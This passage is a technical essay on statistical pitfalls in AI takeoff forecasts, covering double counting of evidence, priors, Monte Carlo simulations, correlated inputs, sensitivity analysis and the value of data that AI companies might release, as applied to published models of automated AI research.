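Bayesian updating counts the data twice if the expert's prior already reflects them. Erdil and colleagues call this a "double update" and warn against letting knowledge of the data influence the prior.

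Suppose an expert starts with a median of 1 for r and a standard deviation of 1 in ln r. She reads an analysis that gives 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and updates correctly. Her median is now 1.31, her standard deviation is 0.45, and her probability that r exceeds 1 is 73%. A modeller then interviews her, takes her answer as a prior, and updates it on the same analysis. The median barely moves, to 1.35, but the standard deviation falls to 0.33 and the probability rises to 82%, even though the second update used no new evidence.

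This is hard to avoid in takeoff modelling because almost everyone qualified to answer has read the published estimates. The cleanest solution is to ask experts before they see a new analysis, but that works only once. Erdil and colleagues recommend starting from a broad prior and adding any independent reasons to narrow it as separate evidence. In an interview, that means asking the expert what she knows from her own work, such as how often her team's small experiments predict what happens in large models, and leaving her overall opinion of r out of the calculation.

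If the modeller has only the overall opinion, she can use it alone or pool it logarithmically with the data. Both choices waste some information, but they don't create false confidence.

### Several papers, one source

Agreement between published papers can be just as misleading when they rely on the same sources. Davidson and Houlden state that their paper and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) draw heavily on estimates that Epoch AI researchers published in 2024. GATE also relies on Epoch AI's work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites Erdil and colleagues as the most detailed study available and concludes that rapidly accelerating software growth is plausible, though the evidence is "not conclusive".

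The newer estimates are only partly independent. Ho and Whitfill counted papers in the same way as the earlier work and selected computer vision papers with the same two database categories. Chan and colleagues then relied on those results. A reader who found r above 1 in each of these papers might wrongly think that six teams had confirmed it independently.

Suppose five papers each estimate r with a median of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in ln r. If they all rest on one dataset, the probability that r exceeds 1 is 70%, but a modeller who treats them as independent would get a standard deviation of 0.22 and a probability of 88%.

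To avoid counting the same data twice, the modeller has to trace every estimate back to its raw data before combining any of them. She first pools the estimates that share a dataset, without narrowing the spread, and then combines the resulting groups. She has to trace the data on efficiency as well as the data on effort. For language models, Ho and Whitfill make one estimate from OpenAI's staff and computing budget and another from counts of papers. The two estimates use different data on effort but a similar figure for algorithmic progress, so an error in that figure would affect both.

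### Bounds that nothing can cross

A log-uniform distribution gives zero probability to anything outside its limits, and later evidence cannot change that, because in Bayesian updating zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero. Logarithmic pooling has the same problem. If one source has a hard limit, the pooled distribution gives zero probability to every value beyond it, whatever probability the other sources give those values. Linear pooling only reduces their probability.

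Davidson and Houlden's range for r, 0.4 to 3.6, excludes some values that researchers take seriously. Ho and Whitfill get 0.32 when they correct their OpenAI estimate for fixed computation. Davidson and Houlden themselves reached a figure of 4 halfway through their adjustments. If they had stopped there and applied the same factor of 3, the range would have been 1.3 to 12, and r > 1 would have been certain. If they had stopped after the next adjustment, for computation, the lower limit would have been exactly 1.

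Replacing the limits with the 5th and 95th percentiles of a log-normal distribution solves most of this. It leaves 10% of the probability outside the old range, including about 2% below 0.32. A modeller who wants to keep her original distribution can mix it with a much wider one, weighted at perhaps 10%. That weight is arbitrary, but so is a weight of zero, which is harder to defend. Some hard limits are still justified. For example, a modeller who is certain that extra research never slows progress can reasonably exclude negative values of r.

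### When the prior decides the answer

A prior always has some influence on an estimate, and with little data it can have more influence than the data do. Erdil and colleagues tried to limit this influence by using a very wide prior for r, which treats r and 1/r identically and puts only about 42% of its probability between 0.4 and 3.6.

Even so, they found that their prior for the overall pace of progress had a large effect on the results. When a field had only one observed growth rate, the calculation tended to attribute a slower pace partly to diminishing returns, which lowered r. For linear programming, the median was 1.08 and the simple ratio was 1.51, so a reader who saw only the median would not know that the prior might have lowered it.

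The choice of prior can strongly affect the result. If the data alone give an estimate of 1.2 for r, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in ln r, the posterior probability that r exceeds 1 is 81% with a prior uniform in r, 64% with a log-uniform prior, and 45% with a prior uniform in 1/r. With a standard deviation of 0.2, these probabilities would be 87%, 82% and 76%. Better data reduce the influence of the prior but don't remove it.

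Climate scientists have had the same dispute over climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Sensitivity is inversely proportional to the strength of the feedbacks that return the planet to balance, so the two are related in the same way as r and 1/r. Many researchers used a uniform prior for sensitivity because they believed it was neutral. A uniform prior from 0 to 20°C puts 70% of the probability above 6°C before any data are considered, and weak data can't remove all of it.

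Annan and Hargreaves (2011) argued in *On the Generation and Interpretation of Probabilistic Estimates of Climate Sensitivity* that much of the probability published studies gave to extreme warming came from uniform priors. With priors they considered reasonable, the upper 95% limit fell to around 4°C. A prior that is uniform in feedback strength isn't neutral either, since it favours low sensitivity.

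Climate scientists made more progress by adding evidence. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) combined studies of physical processes such as cloud formation with the record of recent warming and evidence from ancient climates. Its main calculation gave a 90% range of 2.3 to 4.7°C. The range changed under other assumptions, including a different prior, but its upper end never exceeded 5.7°C.

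Takeoff modellers can copy the second part of that approach immediately, by publishing the prior beside the posterior and repeating the calculation with priors uniform in r, in ln r and in 1/r. The first part is harder, because reducing the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.2 would take about six independent estimates of equal quality, and the many papers on r draw on few independent sources.

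## Running the uncertainty through the model

The simplest published forecast uses one value for each parameter. Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI research. They assume full automation and ignore any shortage of computation or data. The pace of progress is then proportional to A^0.39, so each doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and takes 76% as long as the one before.

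The pace becomes ten times faster after log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months and add up nine of them:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Some two months later, the formula gives infinite efficiency.

The inputs are not quite consistent. A first doubling of 4.5 months means that algorithms improve about sixfold a year, but Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r for language models assumes about threefold. At threefold, the first doubling takes 7.6 months and the 17 months become 29. If sixfold is right, r should be higher than they estimate.

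The calculation also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out the jump in research effort at full automation. If that jump immediately made progress eight times faster, the same nine doublings would take about two months.

### The same calculation with other values of r

Ho and Whitfill's 90% credible intervals include values of r that lead to very different outcomes. The table below holds λ at 1.40 and the first doubling at 4.5 months, and varies β to produce each r.

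| r | Source of the value | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | Low end, reinforcement learning | 4.9 times | Never |
| 0.73 | Low end, computer vision | 1.4 times | Never |
| 1.07 | Low end, language models | 0.94 times | 5.6 years |
| 1.39 | Average used by Chan and colleagues | 0.76 times | 17 months |
| 2.09 | High end, computer vision | 0.60 times | 10 months |
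| 3.21 | High end, language models | 0.51 times | 9 months |

With r at 0.38, the third doubling takes almost nine years. With r at 1.07, progress becomes ten times faster, but only after 37 doublings, or about 11 orders of magnitude, and software might well reach its limits before then. When r is above 1.39, even large errors in r change the answer by only a few months.

If r is close to 1, it takes time to tell acceleration from slowdown. After two years, efficiency would have risen 28-fold with r at 0.95 and 62-fold with r at 1.05. Given the measurement errors in today's estimates, someone outside the company might not be able to tell which path the company was on.

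### Drawing the inputs at random

Six calculations can show what is possible but not how probable each outcome is. A Monte Carlo simulation estimates the probabilities by running the model on thousands of random draws. If an outcome occurs in 57% of the runs, its estimated probability is 57%.

The simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* draws four inputs. For each one, the computer picks a random number u between 0 and 1. For a log-uniform distribution it then calculates low × (high/low)^u, and for a uniform distribution low + u × (high − low). Here is one possible draw:

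| Input | Range | Distribution | u | Value drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up at full automation | 2 to 32 | Log-uniform | 0.40 | 6 |
| Returns to research (r) at full automation | 0.4 to 3.6 | Log-uniform | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| Response of the pace to extra labour (p) | 0.15 to 0.6 | Log-uniform | 0.71 | 0.4 |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 years of progress | Uniform | 0.40 | 10 years |

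Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months. They convert gains in capability into extra researchers, which makes their rate faster than most estimates for training efficiency. Because they attribute half of recent AI progress to software, a year of AI progress equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings. A limit 10 years of AI progress away is therefore 80 doublings away.

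Progress is now six times faster, so the first doubling takes half a month, or 15 days. To get the next one, the computer multiplies by

2^(p(1/r − 1)) = 2^(0.4 × (1/1.6 − 1)) = 2^(−0.15) ≈ 0.90

which gives just under 14 days. After each doubling, the computer also lowers r by its starting value divided by the number of doublings to the limit, here 1.6/80, or 0.02. So r is 1.58 for the next step, and the third doubling takes a little over 12 days. The run continues like this:

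| Doublings completed | r | Length of the next doubling | Months since full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 15 days | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 6 days | 3.3 |
| 30 | 1.0 | 2.4 days | 5.7 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 10 days | 8.2 |
| 60 | 0.4 | 5 months | 21 |

Progress accelerates until r falls to 1 and then slows down. Software doubles about 56 times in the first year, which amounts to seven years of AI progress. In the second year it doubles only four or five times, roughly as often as before automation. This run therefore counts as having at least three years of progress in a single year, but not at least ten.

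The steady fall in r is an assumption. Davidson and Houlden say it could easily be wrong in either direction, because returns might collapse while software is still far from the limits or stay high until it is within an order of magnitude of them.

### What Davidson and Houlden found

In 57% of runs, software alone produced at least three years of AI progress within one year, and in 18% it produced at least ten. Davidson and Houlden round these to 60% and 20% and advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. The random draws cause little error. With 10,000 runs, for instance, the standard error of a probability near 57% is half a percentage point.

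They also ran two variants. One accounts for the time needed to train new models. In the draw above, the fastest doublings take less than three days, but Chan and colleagues note that training runs can now last three months or more. The variant assumes that whenever the pace of progress doubles, training has to become twice as fast, and the company uses up one doubling of software to achieve that. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after five doublings of software, it doubles after six instead.

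The other variant starts before full automation, when AI adds 10% to the pace of software progress, and the boost grows over five years to the sampled value. Software starts further from its limits, so Davidson and Houlden raise the median of r from 1.2 to 1.7 and the median distance to the limits from 11 years to 14.

| Version | At least 3 years in 1 year | At least 10 years in 1 year | At least 3 years in 4 months | At least 10 years in 4 months |
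|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulation | 57% | 18% | 41% | 12% |
| With retraining | 57% | 19% | 41% | 14% |
| With gradual automation | 59% | 32% | 48% | 24% |

Retraining hardly matters, partly because the same rule also makes slowdowns gentler. That conclusion holds only if companies can always trade efficiency for shorter training, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far they can.

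Davidson and Houlden write that their conclusion holds in both variants. That is true of the three-year result, but gradual automation raises the chance of ten years' progress in one year from 18% to 32%. That is still unlikely, but a reader might prepare for it differently at 32% than at 18%.

Some of the results follow almost directly from the input ranges. If the pace never changed after the initial speed-up, three years of progress in one year would require a speed-up of at least 6. Under the log-uniform distribution from 2 to 32, a speed-up that large has a probability of 60%, very close to the simulation's 57%. The simulation's result is therefore weak evidence that progress would keep accelerating.

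The ranges also cap how much progress the simulation can produce. Ten years of progress is impossible in any run whose limit is less than 10 years away, which rules out 40% of the draws in the main simulation. Davidson and Houlden conclude that 30 years of progress in one year won't happen without a major paradigm shift. Their simulation could not have produced that outcome, because they put the limit at most 16 years away.

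### Simulations that begin with partial automation

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to get from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that can automate all of them. His model includes hardware research and growing investment as well as software. Epoch AI wrote the code and published *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which lets readers change the inputs and see the results of 10,000 samples.

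For most parameters, Davidson chose a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value. Half the samples come from between the conservative value and the best guess, and half from between the best guess and the aggressive value, with a log-uniform distribution in each range. The best guess is therefore the median of each input.

The median of the simulation is 2.9 years, while a single run with all the best guesses takes about five. Davidson gives two reasons for the difference. Discarding draws that conflict with the present state of AI shortens the typical gap between partial and full automation, which lowers the median to about four years. Some draws also make AI research easier to automate than the rest of the economy, which lowers it to about three.

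He ran the simulation again with a more aggressive assumption about the computation needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task. He lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 operations to 10^31, assuming 2020 algorithms.

| Training requirement | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (about 10^36 operations) | 0.8 years | 2.9 years | 12.5 years |
| Aggressive (about 10^31 operations) | 0.5 years | 1.7 years | 6.1 years |

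Cutting the requirement by a factor of 100,000 shortens the median takeoff by only 1.2 years, while the top of the range in either row is more than ten times the bottom. The percentiles exclude every run in which full automation comes after 2100, so they describe how long takeoff lasts if full automation arrives this century. At least a tenth of the runs in the standard simulation were excluded for this reason.

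The simulation in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* also starts before full automation. Its developers checked whether improvements in research taste alone, with no extra chips and no better coding, would make progress accelerate after full automation. With the inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the developers, this happens in 38% of runs. The median values are 0.248 for m, the number of times taste doubles per doubling of effective compute, and 0.315 for β. Each doubling of research speed then takes

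2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

times as long as the one before, so the median case slows down.

This 38% isn't directly comparable with the 58% chance that r exceeds 1 in Davidson and Houlden's inputs, because their r counts every kind of software improvement. In the AI Futures model, runs in which taste alone isn't enough can also reach superintelligence quickly, since a company's supply of chips keeps growing.

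### Parameters that belong together

Drawing every parameter independently produces implausible combinations. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, p is λ multiplied by labour's weight in research effort, and their formula for the initial speed-up uses the same two numbers. With λ at 0.6, a p of 0.15 implies a speed-up of about 4, and a p of 0.6 implies one of more than 200. Yet the simulation can combine a p of 0.15 with a speed-up of 32, which means that labour matters a great deal at the moment of automation and very little afterwards.

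The returns to research (r) and the distance to the limits are also linked, because Davidson and Houlden's last adjustment to r depended on how far away the limits were. A draw with nearby limits should therefore tend to have a lower r, but Davidson and Houlden sample the two independently.

Links like this matter most for extreme outcomes. Suppose very fast progress requires both an r above 2, which has a 27% probability in their distribution, and limits more than 13 years away, which has a 30% probability. With each parameter's distribution unchanged, both conditions hold in 8% of runs if the parameters are independent, about 14% if their correlation is 0.5, and 27% if the highest values of r always come with the most distant limits.

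To draw correlated values, the computer starts with two independent numbers, z₁ and z₂, from a standard normal distribution. It keeps z₁ and replaces z₂ with

0.5·z₁ + √(1 − 0.5²)·z₂

which has a correlation of 0.5 with z₁. It then converts both numbers to percentiles and looks up those percentiles in the two parameters' distributions. If z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0.2, the percentiles are the 84th and 75th, which give an r of 2.5 and limits 13.5 years away.

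The modeller still has to choose the correlation, usually without data. Davidson gave his 2023 model a strong correlation between the growth of investment in different parts of AI, because he thought a surge of investment in software research would probably come with one in hardware. He gave it medium correlations between the training requirement and two other inputs, the growth of investment and the gap between partial and full automation. He later thought he had set the correlations too high, which would make very fast and very slow takeoffs too common. The hard limits on his inputs have the opposite effect, making these extremes less common.

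### Discarding draws that don't match history

Historical data can create correlations without anyone having to guess them. Suppose a modeller considers three values of λ and three of β, and treats all nine combinations as equally probable. Research effort has been growing at a continuous rate of 0.75 a year, which means doubling about every 11 months. If progress is steady, each combination predicts how many times efficiency should have grown per year:

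| | β = 0.2 | β = 0.4 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.3 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| λ = 0.6 | 9.5 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| λ = 1.2 | 90 | 9.5 | 3.1 |

Before she looks at the record, r exceeds 1 in six of the nine combinations, or 67%. One combination predicts 90-fold growth a year, far more than researchers have observed at the frontier. If she accepts growth of 1.5 to 10 times a year, the range of most published estimates, she discards two combinations and the probability that r exceeds 1 rises to 71%. If she is confident that the true growth rate is between 2 and 6 times a year, only the combinations on the diagonal remain, and the probability is 100% because r is 1.5 in all of them.

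λ and β were independent at the start, but on the diagonal a high λ always comes with a high β. This supports Davidson and Houlden's decision to draw r and p independently. A critic could object that λ and β are the more basic quantities, so a modeller should draw those and calculate r. They reply that the best evidence is about r, and that a higher p should therefore lead her to infer a higher β. The surviving combinations behave in just this way, with the same r whatever the value of λ.

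The record is still not enough to separate λ from β, so the time progress would take to speed up tenfold varies by a factor of four across the three remaining combinations.

Accepting or rejecting draws is crude, because a draw whose prediction falls just inside the accepted range keeps full weight, while one just outside is discarded. A modeller can instead weight each run by how probable it makes the observed data. This is Bayesian updating, and it carries the same risk of counting data twice.

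Davidson ran into this problem in his 2023 simulation. He rejected draws that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. But his distribution for the training requirement already accounted for fully capable AI not having arrived. He therefore kept each draw's training requirement and redrew only the other parameters, which lowered the median gap between partial and full automation from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

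An invented example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose full automation needs 10^28, 10^32 or 10^36 operations, the gap between that requirement and the requirement for automating 20% of tasks is 2, 4 or 6 orders of magnitude, and all nine combinations are equally probable. The largest model so far used 10^25 operations and can't do 20% of tasks. If full automation needs 10^28 operations, a gap of 4 or 6 is impossible, because the largest model would already be able to do 20% of tasks.

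Discarding those two combinations leaves seven. The median gap is still 4, and the probability of the lowest requirement falls from 33% to 14%. If the modeller instead keeps the requirement and redraws the gap, as Davidson did, the probability of the lowest requirement stays at 33%, that requirement always comes with a gap of 2, and the median gap falls to 2. So the same fact about the present can make full automation look harder to reach or takeoff look shorter, depending on which parameters the modeller lets it change.

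A filter also goes out of date. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported in 2026 that AI systems were completing 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision. The figure is self-reported and covers one company, but anyone rerunning the 2023 simulation today would have to reconsider the 5% threshold, because it might reject the draws that best describe the present.

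In 17% of all the AI Futures group's runs, research taste improves at least as explosively as in the group's earlier AI 2027 model. Among runs in which AI becomes a superhuman coder in 2027, the share is 35%. Learning that AI had become a superhuman coder in 2027 would therefore roughly double the model's probability of a very fast takeoff. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the probability rises partly because some parameters affect automation both before and after AI reaches that level, and partly because the group chose to correlate the growth of coding ability with the growth of research taste.

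### Medians that fall between two outcomes

Suppose r is equally likely to be 0.73 or 2.09, the two ends of the interval for computer vision. Under Chan and colleagues' formula, progress either never becomes ten times faster or does so in about 10 months. Putting the average, 1.41, into the formula gives 17 months, which neither value of r produces.

The median can be a poor guide even in real simulations, where outcomes are continuous. In the AI Futures simulation with Lifland's inputs, superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task) follows the automation of coding within one year in 26% of runs and within three years in 43%. A commenter who had discussed the model with its developers gave the median as five years. So only about 7% of runs take between three and five years, compared with 26% that take less than one. Planning for a takeoff of about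 five years would mean preparing for one of the less common results.

A modeller can avoid this by reporting the share of runs in which progress accelerates, then giving separate percentiles for the runs that accelerate and those that don't. For the AI Futures model, that would mean one set of dates for the 38% of runs in which better research taste is enough by itself, and another for the 62% in which a company also needs better coding or more chips.

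## Finding which uncertain numbers decide the answer

A simulation shows how uncertain the outcome is. To find which inputs cause that uncertainty, a modeller can use sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and recording how much the result changes. Parameters that change it a lot need better data, and the others can remain rough guesses.

### Changing one parameter at a time

The simplest method is to vary one parameter across its range while holding the others at their central values. This takes only a few runs, and the results are easy to read. But it misses cases where the answer depends on two parameters both having unusual values.

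Tadepalli's model provides an example. In his model, software progress keeps accelerating only if efficiency returns and capability returns both exceed 1. Efficiency returns are the number of times AI's running efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Capability returns concern the research tasks that only humans can do. Those tasks put a ceiling on total research output, however much AI labour a company has, and capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles for each doubling of research input:

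capability returns = k · s · g_h / [(1 − σ) · g_R]

Here g_h is the growth rate of METR's time horizon, s is the share of that growth that comes from software, g_R is the growth rate of research staff, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. The remaining parameter, k, describes how research work divides between short and long tasks. If k is high, very long tasks make up little of the work, so AI automates the rest quickly as its time horizon grows. At Tadepalli's central value of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that humans still do.

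With all the central values, capability returns are 3.45. Tadepalli thinks k could be as low as 0.52 and σ as low as 0. Putting these values into the formula gives:

| Capability returns | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1.31 | 3.45 | 1.35 |
| k = 0.52 | 1.38 | 0.54 |

If k and σ are both low, capability returns fall to 0.54 and progress slows down. Lowering only k gives returns of 1.38, and lowering only σ gives 1.35. Both are above 1, so an analyst who varies one parameter at a time would conclude that neither can stop the acceleration.

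### Measuring shares of the uncertainty

Variance-based methods avoid this mistake because they vary all the inputs together. The usual measures are Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. Let Y be 1 in every run where acceleration sustains itself and 0 in every other run. If the share of runs with Y = 1 is p, the variance of Y is p(1 − p). A parameter's first-order index is the share of this variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the parameter's true value:

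first-order index = 1 − (average variance after learning the parameter) / (variance before)

Suppose the four combinations in the table are equally probable, and the answer depends only on whether capability returns exceed 1. They do in three of the four cases, so the variance of the answer is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875. If the modeller learns that k is 1.31, the variance falls to 0, because returns exceed 1 for either value of σ. If she learns that k is 0.52, returns exceed 1 in one of the two remaining cases, so the variance is 0.25. The average of these two variances is 0.125, so the index for k is 1 − 0.125/0.1875, or one third.

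The first-order index for σ is also one third. The remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction between the two parameters, so it disappears only when she knows both values. A parameter's total index is its first-order index plus its interactions, which gives two thirds for each parameter here, even though the one-at-a-time method made both seem unimportant.

The standard calculation assumes that the inputs are independent. In *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which scores organisations on how economically they use AI, one input had a first-order index of 0.69 and a total index of 0.48. The total includes the first-order part, so it should not be smaller. The paper attributes the result to correlated inputs.

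### What published analyses single out

Tadepalli calculated Sobol indices for his six inputs using 200,000 draws. The rate of efficiency progress has the highest first-order index, at 0.45. The growth of research staff is next at 0.11, and none of the other four is above 0.02. Learning the other five inputs would remove only 24% of the uncertainty, so the total index for efficiency progress is 0.76. Acceleration sustains itself in 49% of all draws, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

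Nobody knows k or σ well, yet both rank low. This is because efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80% of the draws, so the exact level of capability returns seldom affects the outcome.

The ranking depends on the ranges that Tadepalli chose. His four sources for efficiency progress give continuous growth rates from 0.09 to 1.17 a year, but he sets the width of the distribution from the sources' own error margins and leaves out the disagreement between them. Including that disagreement would probably make efficiency progress matter even more. He also draws the inputs independently, although he calculates s from an estimate of algorithmic progress, and faster algorithmic progress would tend to raise efficiency growth too. The index ranks only the inputs in the model, which leaves out computation for experiments, so the low score for σ doesn't show that a shortage of chips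 would be unimportant.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) looks at a different result, the year when AI does 99% of AI research and development. METR varied each parameter in turn and drew the others from their priors, so the findings don't depend on one set of central values. Faster diminishing returns (a higher β) and slower automation delayed the date most, and the other parameters had modest effects.

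In the AI Futures group's model, the date when AI automates coding depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. When one user of the interactive version removed that assumption, the date moved to 2042. The group's median was late 2030.

Epoch AI published what it calls a "superficial" analysis of parameter importance for Davidson's 2023 model. One reviewer thought the most important input was probably the gap in effective compute between partial and full automation. If the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a smaller gap shortens takeoff but delays full automation, because AI starts to be useful for research later and has less time to speed it up.

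A small change in an input can also change a model's output a lot because of a computing error. Epoch AI warns that GATE's results become unreliable for some parameter values because the program fails to find the true optimum. It advises users who get a surprising result to change the settings slightly and see whether the result changes a lot.

### Solving for the missing number

All these methods need a range for every parameter, but there is so little evidence on how research effort responds to AI capability that any range for it would be arbitrary. Cunningham and colleagues therefore used a threshold analysis. They fixed the parameters they could estimate, calculated how large the unknown one would have to be for acceleration to sustain itself, and asked whether its real value is likely to be that large.

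They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which turns their condition into

(return to research) × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

The 6.5 comes from regressing models' ECI scores on the logarithm of their training computation, so doubling the computation adds about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount. They set both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs to triple each year, which makes the return to research ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. Each additional point then requires research effort to rise by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

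At this threshold, each doubling of research effort leads to exactly one more. Doubling research effort doubles algorithmic efficiency, which raises models' scores by 4.5 points. If each point makes research 15% more productive, compounded, those points double research effort again. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

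To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points less. Studies from that time didn't clearly show that AI made engineers more productive, so they assumed no gain at the start. For the end of the period they used the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in a 2026 survey. The average rise is

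ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

or about 9% per point. Multiplying 0.087 by 6.5 gives 0.56, so each round of improvement would produce a next round only about half as large. The assumption about the starting point makes little difference. If AI had slowed engineers down at first as much as it did in METR's 2025 trial, the figure would be about 10%.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. It comes from people's impressions of their own work, and it covers human tasks, which are only part of what goes into research. If computation gets two thirds of the weight, the fourfold gain raises research effort 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

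They also expect the figure to rise, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude models from 2025 made better research decisions than human researchers 50% of the time, while Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. An average over 16 points can hide such a trend. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be 17% per point, above the threshold.

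### How easily the conclusion reverses

The threefold rate of algorithmic progress comes from the 2024 estimate, which covers only pre-training. Cunningham and colleagues also list Ho's guess of tenfold a year, which covers more of the development process, but don't repeat the calculation with it. If research inputs still grow threefold a year, the return becomes ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1, and the threshold falls to 1/(2.1 × 6.5), or about 7% per point. The estimated 9% is then above the threshold, which reverses the conclusion.

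The crossover comes when algorithms improve about sevenfold a year, which is well within the range of published estimates. The sevenfold figure holds only if the fourfold productivity gain is also right. The next table shows the product of the condition's three terms under different assumptions. Acceleration sustains itself where the product exceeds 1.

| Rise in research effort over 16 ECI points | Algorithms improve 3× a year | 6× a year | 10× a year |
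|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 0.56 | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| 1.6 times | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

Only one of the nine combinations passes. The top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers is a twofold rise in research effort. With that rise, algorithms would have to improve almost fiftyfold a year for a combination to pass.

The tenfold rate also fits badly with the figure of 6.5. Together they imply that better algorithms alone add 15 ECI points a year. Training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year, which should add about 10 more, for a total of about 25. Anthropic's models took more than a year to gain 16. This check is rough because Anthropic doesn't publish its training computation, but it suggests that anyone who adopts the tenfold rate should use a number lower than 6.5, which would raise the threshold again.

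So the calibration moderately supports the view that acceleration wasn't self-sustaining on average over that period, but it is much weaker evidence about the latest models. Chan and colleagues cite the calibration when they write that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold but newer systems are probably approaching it, so their statement isn't independent confirmation.

### What better data would be worth

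The value of information is how much someone expects it to improve their decision. Information that couldn't change the decision has no value, however much uncertainty it removes.

Suppose an official can spend $3 million on preparations that would prevent a $10 million loss if acceleration sustains itself. Suppose also that the probability of this is Tadepalli's 49%, though he says that figure isn't a probability. Without preparations, the expected loss is $4.9 million, so she should prepare. If she could first learn the rate of efficiency progress, she would have a one-in-five chance of finding it in the slowest fifth. None of the draws there accelerate, so she could skip the preparations and save the $3 million. The information is therefore worth at least $600,000 to her. Learning σ is worth nothing to her if she would prepare whatever its value.

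Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for many kinds of data, including how they divide research spending, how much computation they use to run AI systems for research, and how much algorithms have improved at several scales. One way to rank these requests is by how much the data from each could change the calibration.

Data on algorithmic gains at several scales could move the threshold furthest. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic gains in pre-training are 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Those rates put the threshold at 42% and 18% per ECI point, compared with 7% at the tenfold rate. The same data would test the assumption behind the 6.5 figure, that algorithmic gains raise capability as much as equal gains in computation. Tadepalli also puts efficiency progress first, but he needs data on gains in running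 efficiency, so companies would have to report both kinds of gain.

The next uncertain quantity is inference, the computation companies use to run AI for research. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if companies spend efficiently, the rise in research effort per ECI point equals inference's share of research spending multiplied by γ (gamma). γ measures how much extra inference would be as useful as one more ECI point. Older estimates of γ range from 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, inference would have to make up just over half of research spending to reach the 15% threshold, and at 0.15 even the entire budget wouldn't be enough.

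No company has published the share of its research computing that goes to internal coding, and it can't be calculated from OpenAI's reported 100-fold rise. If internal coding now takes 1% of OpenAI's research computing, and computing accounts for two thirds of research spending, research effort rises by at most 0.2% per ECI point. If it takes 50%, the increase could be 10% per point. We could distinguish these cases if OpenAI published its share.

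The number would still need careful interpretation, because the returns from spending more on AI researchers may diminish quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

The split of spending between staff and experiments matters least for this calibration, because staff and computation have grown at similar rates. If staff grew 2.5-fold a year and computation 3.3-fold, the threshold would be between 13% and 17% however the company divided its budget. The split matters far more for predicting what happens after full automation with a fixed stock of chips, because it determines the size of the Cobb-Douglas correction to r.

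The order changes again if we consider the cost of obtaining each number. A company can get spending and inference figures from its own records, but measuring algorithmic gains at several scales means training old and new designs many times. The inference share is probably the best number to request first, because it costs little to produce and outsiders have no estimate of it.

### What companies have released

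Later in September 2026, after Cunningham and colleagues' paper came out, Anthropic published measurements of how far AI had automated its own research. Tadepalli explains that Anthropic sorted the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how automated it was. Anthropic released overall shares, including the 26% of work that AI completes with only high-level supervision, but not the task list or the individual ratings. Tadepalli couldn't use the data without them, so he estimated capability growth from METR's time horizons instead.

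OpenAI also published measurements of its research in September. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some companies track such figures voluntarily but call the coverage "incomplete and uneven". They note that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI used internally for research or don't say which figures companies must report. They want governments to consider requiring standard figures, including how companies divide their research spending.

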